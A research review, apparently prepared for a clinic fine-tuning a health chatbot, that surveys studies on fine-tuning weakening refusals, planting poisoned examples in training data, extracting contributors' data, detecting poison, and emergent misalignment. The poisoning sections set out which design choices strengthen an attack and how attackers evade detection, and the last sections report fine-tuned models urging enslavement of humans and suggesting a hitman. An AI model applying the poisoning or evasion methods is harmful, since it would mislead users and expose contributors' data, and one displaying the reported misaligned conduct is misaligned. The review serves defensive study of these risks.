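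Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tried to find out why a Llama 3.1 model had lost its refusals. They replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the safe version and measured how far this restored the preference for refusing over complying. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of that preference. But the final layer comes immediately before the output, so copying its state is almost the same as copying the first word of the safe model's answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that refusals are easy to restore than that the fault lies in the final layer.

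Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3 8B in *DataShield*. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests stayed clearly separate, but a measure of its tendency to comply rose sharply.

### Which harmless examples do the damage

Zhang and colleagues used this finding to score training examples before anyone trains on them. They took 100 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and averaged the model's internal state over each kind of answer. Subtracting the refusal average from the compliant average gives a direction that represents compliance. An example scores high if its answer lies much further in that direction than the model's own answer would. To save time, the software uses the model's state at the end of the question to estimate where its own answer would lie.

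The examples all looked harmless, but their effect on refusals differed with their scores. Before this training, Llama 3 8B answered 12.75% of the requests in DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests. It answered 63.75% after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, but only 1.5% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. High-scoring examples in Dolly tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, while low-scoring ones more often asked the model to classify something or find a fact in a supplied passage. One high-scoring example was not entirely harmless, since it explains how to fake a fever to get out of school.

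In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored the risk of training examples by their effect on a model's weights. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones, and recorded how each copy's weights changed. An example's risk score is how much more one training step on it points in the harmful copy's direction than in the safe copy's.

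They then split Dolly by score into five groups of 1,000 examples and trained a separate Qwen3 8B on each. From the highest-scoring group to the lowest, the models answered 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3% of harmful questions. The groups fell in the expected order in 10 of 12 such tests across three models. Scores from Qwen3 8B also ranked the groups correctly for the 14B and 32B versions, so a team could score its data on a small model before training a large one.

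The method depends heavily on the model weights from which it calculates the scores. When those weights were badly chosen, a model trained on the riskiest group answered 38% of the questions instead of 71%, and the groups no longer ranked in the right order. The researchers acknowledge that the scores could also help someone find the harmless data that does the most damage. A score that works on one model may also fail on another. LARF, a rival method, came second to DataShield in most of Zhang and colleagues' filtering tests, but when Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 with Dolly, its "riskiest" group did less damage than its middle one.

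*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a third explanation, that a training example is dangerous if the original model tends to refuse the question and the training data supply an answer. The example then trains the model to comply instead of refusing, just as harmful data would. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues reworded Alpaca instructions to make the model more inclined to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. A content filter flagged none of these examples. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B's replies to one set of harmful requests averaged 2.82 on a harm scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

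Refusals weakened only if the model could not easily treat the new examples as a special case. In a smaller experiment, the researchers added the same alarming words to harmless training questions, either always at the end or in varying positions. The model trained with the words at the end failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests, compared with 69% for the model trained with them in varying positions. They ran each condition only once, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

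The clinic could create such data unintentionally. If its base model refuses to answer ordinary questions about overdoses, fine-tuning on nurses' answers to those questions trains the model to answer where it would have refused. The effect might be smaller than in the experiment, because the researchers chose their wording to provoke refusals.

Wang, Hu and colleagues saw almost no damage from ordinary Alpaca data, whereas Cao and colleagues saw it weaken refusals every time in their seven main models. Both teams trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and drew harmful requests from some of the same benchmarks. But Wang, Hu and colleagues used a cleaned-up version of Alpaca and different training settings, and neither team tested which difference mattered. Llama 3.1 8B also refuses only about 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so training away those refusals can't explain most of the damage that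 Cao and colleagues measured. The general push towards compliance that Zhang and colleagues propose fits the damage better.

Guo and colleagues dispute that a few bad examples are the main cause of weakened refusals. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, it answered 76.2% of the requests in Qi and colleagues' benchmark. Choosing the 100 examples that seemed least likely to interfere with safety lowered the figure only to 52.7% or 66.7%, depending on the ranking method. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same model answered none of the benchmark's requests after training on their 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. The training method may explain much of this disagreement, since Guo and colleagues retrained all the weights and Zhang and colleagues trained an adapter. When Guo and colleagues trained an adapter on 100 Alpaca examples, their figure was only 2.4%.

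### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

The mathematics experiments in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* showed that the prompt used in training, as well as the data, affects a model's refusals. In one comparison, Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat with and without Meta's recommended safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful while staying safe. They tested both versions on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests they had compiled for the study. The table gives the share of requests that each version answered, averaged over three training runs for the fine-tuned versions.

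| | Tested without safety prompt | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Trained without safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Trained with safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

Both fine-tuned versions learned from the same mathematics problems, so the data can't explain the differences between them. Adding the safety prompt after training cut harmful answers from 11.00% to 1.08% in the version trained without it, but raised them from 6.83% to 18.08% in the version trained with it. Fine-tuning also had its own effect, raising the rate from 2.75% to 11.00% when no safety prompt was used at any stage.

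A likely reason is that a model trained to answer every question after the safety prompt learns to treat the prompt as a cue to answer. Lyu and colleagues say they understand the mechanism poorly, but they advise adding the safety prompt only when the model goes into use. With this approach, the model solved slightly fewer of the mathematics problems (30.0% instead of 33.5%). Training with one safety prompt and then switching to another did not solve the problem.

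The approach also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 4.5% of answers were harmful, compared with 27.0% when the safety prompt was present throughout. When Llama 2 was trained on medical conversations, the difference was smaller (1.5% compared with 3.75%), so the clinic might gain less from the approach.

Guo and colleagues later also changed the text instead of the weights, making two versions of Llama 3.1 with weakened refusals begin every reply with a standard apology. Harmful answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. This supports the idea that wording alone can bring back refusals, but a chatbot that opens every answer with an apology would be useless to patients. The experiment also didn't test Lyu and colleagues' advice, so a team using a current model should repeat Lyu and colleagues' comparison on that model before relying on the advice.

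### Repairs and their costs

The most direct remedy is to include refusals in the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues added harmful requests paired with refusals to Alpaca when fine-tuning GPT-3.5. With 250 pairs, the rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 it was still 22.1%, well above the original model's 5.5%. Lyu and colleagues had more success with 2,483 pairs, which cut Llama 2's rate on DirectHarm4 from 11.00% to 0.25%. But such pairs seem to protect best against requests that resemble them. When Lyu and colleagues worded harmful requests like mathematics problems, the model fine-tuned with the pairs answered 14 out of 100, compared with 4 for the original model.

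A team can also add the safety examples after fine-tuning. For a model fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to bring harmful answers down to 0%. For one fine-tuned on 5,000, they needed 50. Scores on general tests mostly held up, although one model lost 10.6 points on a set of yes-or-no questions. Those tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, so a clinic would need to check that separately.

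Filtering removes risky examples before training. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each dataset and discarded the 20% with the highest scores. The table shows the share of DirectHarm4 requests that the models answered.

| Model and data | Original model | All examples | Riskiest fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
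| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 51.25% |

Filtering helped in every case, but the models trained on Dolly still answered about half or more of the harmful requests. Scoring 10,000 examples takes only half an hour on one graphics processor. The lost data may be a bigger drawback, because the filter tends to remove long, open-ended answers, which could be the ones a clinic most wants its chatbot to learn from. Zhang and colleagues report only safety scores for the filtered models, so their results don't show whether filtering made the models less useful.

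Training an adapter instead of all the weights is another partial protection. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 8B answered 2.4% of harmful requests with Guo and colleagues' adapter, compared with 75.4% after full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the model with the adapter answered 44.8%.

None of these repairs is reliable enough to replace testing. The test also has to cover the exact version that will be used, because repeating the same training with a different random seed can change the result. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the share of harmful requests answered varied between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) also reports surprisingly large differences after seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up.

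A safety test partway through training can mislead. In one run by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while much of the drift in the weights occurred, then dropped below 1. Cao and colleagues, who used a learning rate 40 times higher, saw about two fifths of the damage in the first eighth of training.

Results also depend on which harmful requests are used and how replies are scored. One of Lyu and colleagues' models answered 0.26% of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used test, but 11.00% of those in DirectHarm4. Qi and colleagues counted only replies that GPT-4 rated 5, while an unrelated method also called *DataShield* (2026) counts ratings of 4 and 5. A clinic therefore can't judge its chatbot by comparing its result with a published figure.

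A team that downloads a model someone else has fine-tuned has fewer options, because it can't change the training and may not know what data was used. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a patch for such models that requires no further training. The paper studies published fine-tunes with 1 to 2 billion parameters, some of which came without safety notes.

### Is shallow safety training the real fault?

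Someone defending the clinic could argue that if five updates can undo a model's safety training, the original developer did a poor job. Much of the evidence supports this. Qi and colleagues conclude that current safety training makes fairly superficial changes, and Guo and colleagues' tests suggest the same, since ten examples were enough to restore refusals. Base models also differ in how reliably they refuse. Four of Gemma's 15 adapters weakened its refusals, compared with ten of OLMo's, and Ministral answered almost a quarter of harmful requests before anyone fine-tuned it.

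More safety training of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training on refusals, using 256 examples for one version and about 10,000 for another. Both versions then refused every harmful request in the test. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the first version answered 85.7% of the requests and the second answered 59.6%, compared with 75.4% for the model without the extra training. A developer could therefore release a model that refuses every harmful request in testing but answers most of them the first time a customer fine-tunes it. A different kind of safety training might hold up better, though it is harder to make refusals withstand deliberate tampering than fine-tuning on a clinic's data.

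Shallow training can't be the whole explanation, because the same base model can keep or lose its refusals depending on the data used to fine-tune it. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. That rate stayed at or below 1.4% after training on mathematics or medical exam questions, but rose to at least 34% after training on general or programming instructions. The original developer had no say in which data was used. The clinic is also better placed than the developer to compare the finished chatbot with the original model before launch.

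How much blame the clinic deserves for skipping that comparison depends partly on whether it knew of the risk. Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers are unaware of it. The companies that release the models know about it, because researchers have been publishing these results since 2023. These companies could fine-tune each new model on a few popular harmless datasets and publish the refusal rates before and after, so that a clinic would see the risk when choosing a model.

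## Planted examples in fine-tuning data

In the previous section, training examples weakened refusals mostly by accident. When a team trains on other people's contributions, someone can also write examples deliberately to change the model.

### What an outsider can change

Suppose the clinic decides that its nurses' 2,000 answers are too few and adds a public dataset of health questions from a model hub. Strangers wrote most of it. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) assume that such a stranger can add a small number of questions and answers to an otherwise clean dataset, but can't change the original model's weights, the training program, the order of the examples or the system prompt.

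This attacker has much less power than someone who repackages a chat template, but needs no access to anything the clinic owns and doesn't have to know that the clinic exists. Planted examples can also come from users' conversations, not just from downloads. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, describe companies that ask users to submit conversations, and others that keep their chatbot's conversations and train on them later. In the second case, an attacker only has to chat with the bot. The clinic would be open to this attack if it trained its next model on patients' chat logs.

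### How a few examples tie a behaviour to one task

Fine-tuning makes the answers in the dataset more probable. Imagine that 1,000 of the clinic's examples cover doses, test results and opening hours, while ten planted ones answer questions about sleep by recommending one brand of tablet. No other example is about sleep, so nothing in the data trains the model to answer those questions differently. If the model at first gives the brand name a probability of 0.01 where it appears, that word adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts this to about 0.7. If training goes through the data six times, as in *PoisonForge*, the model sees a planted example sixty times, and each time can raise the probability further.

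The clinic's good examples limit the behaviour to questions about sleep. If the model also began naming the tablet in answers about opening hours, it would give less probability to the correct words there, and the loss would rise. Training therefore teaches the model to distinguish questions about sleep from all others, so the good examples help to hide the attack.

*PoisonForge* describes task-level poisoning, an attack that needs no separate trigger, unlike a backdoor, because the targeted task itself sets it off. The attack reaches every user who makes that kind of request. Ordinary tests look normal if they leave out the task, but a tester who happens to try it can see the attack.

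### Worst settings and averages

Sun, Suri and colleagues trained adapters for 12 open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each training set contained ten planted examples and 1,000 honest ones from 20 tasks. The planted examples belonged to a creative task, such as writing a poem from a title, and their answers mentioned a year, an animal, a place or a person. The attack success rate is the share of the model's later poems that contained the planted word. If the attacker had planted a whole category, such as years, any word from that category counted.

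On the poem task, with answers of about 500 words, the researchers tried 16 versions of the poison on every model.

| Model | Average success over 16 versions | Success of the best version | Planted words in other tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 38.4% | 72.9% | 0.19% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 35.8% | 70.8% | 0.25% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 41.6% | 81.5% | 0.46% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 43.8% | 86.3% | 1.38% |
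| Mistral 7B | 25.9% | 57.1% | 1.33% |
| Qwen-2 3B | 30.1% | 73.7% | 0.25% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 37.1% | 80.7% | 0.18% |
| Qwen-2 14B | 52.2% | 90.5% | 0.35% |
| Qwen-2 32B | 47.6% | 91.0% | 0.18% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 33.7% | 84.9% | 0.21% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 46.5% | 91.5% | 0.16% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 32.7% | 77.5% | 0.74% |

The headline result, that 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%, uses whichever version worked best on each model. The average over all versions and models was 38.8%, and poems were the easiest target. On the other two main tasks, expanding a summary into a story and writing a story from a list of facts, the averages were 22.0% and 12.3%. An attacker who guessed at a design would probably get closer to the averages. One who first tested designs on a similar model could do better, and each training run took only about half an hour on one graphics processor.

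The paper also reports that leakage to other tasks stayed below 0.5%, but this too is an average (0.47%). Three models exceeded it, and in the worst single setting the planted words appeared in 6.6% of answers to unrelated tasks. Even so, a tester reading a few dozen ordinary answers would usually see nothing odd. General tests of knowledge and reasoning would not reveal the poisoning either, because the poisoned models' scores differed from the originals' by only one percentage point on average and were sometimes higher.

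A real team might be harder to fool. The planted examples were the only ones in the training set for their task, whereas a health dataset would probably also contain honest answers about sleep, which could counteract the planted ones. When the attacker planted one fixed word, Sun, Suri and colleagues wrote it in capitals, in some versions five times in a single answer. Anyone who skimmed those examples would probably notice, though the researchers call their planted examples indistinguishable from honest ones. The planted words were also harmless, so the success rates show how readily a model picks up an inserted word, but are weaker evidence of how readily it would pick up advice that contradicts its earlier training.

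### Which choices made the poison stronger

Repeating a fixed word within each planted answer had the clearest effect. When each answer mentioned the word once, the attack succeeded 26.0% of the time on average, and with five mentions it succeeded 57.7% of the time. Repetition matters a lot because ten examples give the model little to learn from.

Whether it worked better to plant one word or assorted words from a category depended on the category. With five mentions, planting assorted years succeeded 77.9% of the time, against 64.5% for repeating a single year. But planting assorted people's names succeeded only 12.7% of the time, against 50.4% for a single name. The models had apparently learned a rule about years. The ten planted examples contained seven different years, but the models produced an average of 39, most of which were not in the planted data. Names don't follow such a regular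 pattern, and the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

Long answers were harder to poison. When the planted answers mentioned one fixed word once, the attack's success rate fell from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 11.4% for 1,000-word answers. The planted word makes up less of a long answer, so it influences training less. Tasks that leave the writer free to mention anything were easier to poison than tasks that dictate the content. A clinic's chatbot that explains a supplied leaflet should be a harder target than one that gives open-ended advice on healthy living, though the experiments included no medical tasks.

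The clinic's training settings also matter. Training software often calculates the loss only on the answers. When Sun, Suri and colleagues included the questions too, average attack success on three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. One Qwen model became almost immune (4.4%), while the success rate on Gemma-2 9B fell only from 33.5% to 26.3%.

They also found that poison worked far better on adapters (43.1%) than on fully retrained models (4.7%), but the full retraining used a learning rate ten times lower. If adapters are more vulnerable to poison, the clinic faces a trade-off, because Guo and colleagues found them better at preserving refusals. In *Localize-and-Detect*, an October 2026 follow-up, three researchers from the same group (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea) fully retrained 72 poisoned copies of Llama 3.1 8B with various settings. Sixteen of the copies produced the planted content in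 at least 60% of answers to the targeted task, so a team can't rely on full fine-tuning to keep poison out. All 16 had the higher of the learning rates, which suggests that the learning rate explains much of the gap between adapters and full retraining.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In *PoisonForge*, a model's size was the weakest predictor of the attack's success. The researchers calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, over 864 combinations of model, task and poison. After they allowed for the other factors, the correlation with success was 0.05 for size, which could easily be chance, compared with 0.46 for the choice of task, −0.40 for the length of the answer and 0.37 for the number of mentions.

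An earlier study came to a different conclusion. At the AI conference AAAI in 2025, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, reported that larger models learn bad behaviour from poisoned data faster. They trained adapters for 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were bad, and the researchers made three kinds:

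- helpful answers to harmful requests, mixed into passages from books
- hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, mixed into the same passages
- website code that was safe when the prompt gave one year and contained a security flaw when it gave the next.

Only the code dataset represents an outsider planting examples, and it is also the only one that creates a backdoor. The harmful answers represent a customer hiding bad data from a company's checks, and the Biden answers represent an honest company whose news articles happen to favor one side.

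Bowen and colleagues scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after training, then estimated how the change in score varied with the logarithm of model size within each family. If they used the natural logarithm, training would raise the score of a model ten times as large by about 0.15 more on harmful answers and 0.09 more on bias. Both effects were statistically significant. The corresponding estimate for the backdoor was about 0.06 and could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

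Gemma-2 was the only family in which larger versions learned less. Bowen and colleagues point out that this may reflect an unusually vulnerable 2-billion-parameter model more than unusually robust large ones. Without Gemma-2, the effect of size is significant for all three datasets by the end of training. But they dropped the family after seeing that it didn't fit the trend, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks.

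The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that models of every size they tried could learn from a small share of bad data. The studies differ partly in what the models had to learn, since inserting a word in a poem is quite different from giving up refusals. They also compared model sizes differently. Bowen and colleagues compared large and small models within a family, while Sun, Suri and colleagues pooled all the families into three size groups, where differences between makers can hide the effect of size.

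Their own table gives some support to the earlier study when each model family is considered separately. Average success rises from 30.1% to 47.6% between the smallest and largest Qwen-2 models, and from 33.7% to 46.5% between the two Qwen-3 models. It hardly changes between the two Llamas, and it falls by 2.6 points for Gemma-2, which may be chance. Size may well matter, but even the rise across the Qwen-2 models is smaller than the effect of mentioning a fixed word five times instead of once. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) poisoned the original training data of three small models and also found that success rose with size.

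Using a smaller model therefore does not protect the clinic. If the clinic moves to a larger model in the same family, it should repeat its tests, because data that did little harm to the smaller model could do more harm to the larger one.

### Making a model reveal other people's data

An attacker can also use planted examples against other contributors. In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea showed that a few planted contributions could make a fine-tuned model reveal questions that other people had supplied. The attacker sees only the fine-tuned model's output and doesn't know which base model the company used.

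The planted examples teach the model to respond to requests for a question on a given topic with one like those in its training data. The attacker knows only the planted questions, but the model also does this with the other questions in the data. After the company launches the model, the attacker asks for questions on hundreds of topics, many times each, and collects the results.

The researchers tried this on four open-weight models, using 5,040 honest examples from collections of mathematics and programming problems. With 50 planted examples, the share of other people's questions that Qwen2.5 14B reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.38% (about 120 questions) to 8.84% (about 445). For Llama 3.1 8B on the second collection, the share rose from 1.90% to 5.85%.

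These are among the larger effects. With 100 planted examples, leakage rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but in one it rose only from 1.19% to 1.28%. An attacker who could only chat with the company's model, and so had to let it write the answers, extracted fewer questions. Qwen2.5 14B then leaked 3.49% of the mathematics questions, compared with 8.44% when the attacker could submit finished examples. The attacker also has to pick out the real questions from tens of thousands of outputs, most of which do not closely match anything in the training data.

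Even without an attacker, fine-tuning raised the share of the mathematics problems that Qwen2.5 14B reproduced from 0.04% to 2.38%. If the clinic trained a model on patients' messages, the model could reproduce some of them even if nobody had planted anything. The rate for medical messages might be quite different, since a mathematics problem has a more predictable form than a patient's account of a rash.

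A simple precaution is to count only the answers in the loss, so that the model gets no direct practice at writing the questions. Furukawa and Oprea found that this reduced leakage, though poisoning still increased leakage in most cases. But the opposite setting, which counts the questions too, weakened the poison in *PoisonForge*. A clinic that trains on private messages should probably prioritize privacy and look for planted recommendations another way. Removing names and identifying details before training would also limit the harm from any leak.

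### Finding poison before and after training

Filters that score training examples for quality or oddness do not reliably remove poisoned ones. Furukawa and Oprea found this, as did Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*.

Checks on the finished model can also fail, and a team testing its own model may not know what to look for. OpenAI's moderation system disabled the versions of GPT-4o that Bowen and colleagues had trained on harmful answers, but it let a slightly altered dataset through. The model trained on that dataset refused only 4% of harmful requests, down from 94%.

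*Localize-and-Detect* checks a fine-tuned model for signs of planted examples without using the training data. The auditor needs the fine-tuned model, the original and a list of tasks that an attacker might have targeted. The method first gives both models the same text, compares the probabilities they assign to the next word, and picks the three tasks on which the models differ most. Because honest fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, the method then collects 90 answers from each model on each of these tasks. It raises an alarm if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

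Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea tested this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with 10, 30 or 50 planted examples and a list of 141 tasks. They counted an attack as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers.

| Poisoned models | Number | Correct task reported |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (60% of answers or more) | 53 | 45 |
| Weaker attacks | 55 | 11 |
| All | 108 | 56 |

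The method named the wrong task for one other model. Results for Qwen2.5 7B were similar, with 61 of 108 correct. Among 30 models fine-tuned on clean data, the method wrongly flagged one, because the phrase "make sure" kept appearing in that model's summaries of conversations.

The method did well to catch 45 of 53 successful attacks, but weaker attacks also matter. An attack that made a chatbot recommend an unsuitable tablet in 40% of its answers about sleep would count as failed here, and the method would probably miss it. Lowering the 60% threshold would catch more of these attacks but also cause more false alarms.

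The more serious assumption is that the list of tasks includes the targeted one. When the researchers took that task off the list, the method judged 100 of the 108 poisoned models clean. Testing every task on the list doesn't solve this, because doing so flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. The method also did worse when the honest data covered more tasks. It named the right task for eight of 12 models when there were 20 tasks, but for at most two when there were 40 or 100. Extending the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought this back to eight, but the second step then took 3.3 times as much computation.

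Finally, the method assumes that the planted content recurs in the same words and that the original model doesn't already use them. Two of the cases it missed were poems with a planted word so common in verse that the original model used it too. An attacker can also escape detection by varying the wording, although this weakened the attack in most tests.

Backdoor detectors don't catch this kind of poisoning. The researchers ran an existing scanner on 18 of their poisoned models, and it flagged none of them. This is expected, because the scanner tries to reconstruct a trigger and these models don't have one.

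The clinic is in a better position than an outside auditor because it knows what its chatbot is for and has the training data. It can list the dozen or so kinds of question that patients ask, collect answers from the original and fine-tuned models, and look for brands, websites or pieces of advice that only the fine-tuned model keeps repeating. If it finds any, it can search the data for the same words and see who contributed them. It can also train a second version without the outside data and compare the two, which might take an extra hour with an adapter.

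### Whether it has happened

A search of 2026 news found no confirmed case in which planted fine-tuning data had harmed anyone. Recent warnings are based on experiments. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) cites a laboratory study in which 250 documents in a model's original training data, rather than its fine-tuning data, were enough to plant a backdoor. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft research post, discusses how poisoned datasets can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) reports that, in a demonstration, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned open-weight models for less than 100 dollars.

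Some people have the motive and organisation to poison AI systems, but the known campaigns don't target fine-tuning datasets. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to the subject. Such groups post false stories online where AI tools will pick them up, and once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The false text reached the tool through the web. There may be known cases of poisoned training data in machine learning more broadly, since InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* includes a review of real-world incidents.

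The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because poisoning would be hard to confirm. If the clinic's chatbot kept recommending a particular tablet, a patient might take this for ordinary bad advice. To prove poisoning, the clinic would need to have kept the exact dataset. It would have to find the examples responsible, retrain the model without them and show that the recommendation disappeared. It would also have to show that whoever contributed them meant to change the model, since an enthusiastic customer could have written the same ten answers in good faith.

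## Narrow training data, broad misbehaviour

The planted examples in *PoisonForge* changed how models wrote poems and almost nothing else. Other narrow datasets change a model's answers on subjects that don't appear in the data. Toxic data is hard to define because harmful content in one small area can worsen a model's behaviour in general, and a trait can pass from one model to another through data with no harmful content.

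### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in a February 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned the flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks. It also wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

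The researchers measured broad misbehaviour with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and coherent answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate reached about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, but the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect. For the main open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the rate stayed below 10%.

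Comparisons with models trained on other datasets narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, although the latter did comply. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing such requests, so their misalignment differs from the loss of refusals that harmless fine-tuning can cause.

The third dataset contained the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intention an answer implies, and that giving flawed code to someone who didn't ask for it implies malice. A filter that read only the answers could not distinguish the two datasets.

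*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later made this result less clear-cut. GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom version gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but adding wording about preparing class materials raised the rate to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone did not cause the increase. GPT-4o showed little effect (0.3%). For GPT-4.1, at least, the legitimate reason given in the training data had partly hidden the misalignment.

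### Bad advice and smaller models

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for a clearer version of the effect in small open-weight models. They wrote three datasets, one each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports, and used them to train Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Betley and colleagues report that up to 40% of a model's answers were misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a model with 14 billion parameters reached that rate while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports that a rank-1 adapter on a single layer was enough to cause the effect. Larger models were more affected, except in the Gemma family, which was also the exception in Bowen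 and colleagues' poisoning experiments.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar rates with other advice datasets. They used 5,400 subtly harmful answers in each of three subjects and asked the same eight questions 30 times each.

| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
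| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

Versions trained on good advice in the same subjects gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time.

Insecure code has a much weaker effect on open models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned both times. Three others did so once. Bad advice is therefore a greater risk than insecure code for a team with a small open model, though Schreiber and Goldstein used different test questions, which may explain part of the gap.

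Data can cause emergent misalignment without being wrong. Training on a set of unpopular tastes, including a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, has also caused it, and a reviewer checking for toxic content would not remove such examples.

### Do the test questions exaggerate the effect?

Betley and colleagues chose their eight questions after seeing which ones gave interesting answers. One asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, which few people ask a chatbot. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that on 48 questions fixed in advance, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 20% on the eight. A referee objected, in Nature's published *Peer Review File*, that the rate on the 48 questions was about 3% or less for every other model. The same referee doubted that anyone would fine-tune a real product on insecure code.

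The objection is right that the headline figures don't predict how often an ordinary user would get a misaligned answer. But the standard questions can understate the problem, because models give misaligned answers more often when a question resembles their training data. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code that Betley and colleagues tested, including some that had seemed unaffected.

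Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers to plain questions stayed below 0.4%, but a system prompt that asked for answers in a code template raised it to 22.3%. Using a mixture also partly addresses the referee's point about realism, since a team is more likely to have some bad data than only bad data. In experiments by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, GPT-4o became misaligned on ordinary test questions once 25% of its health data or 75% of its code data was bad.

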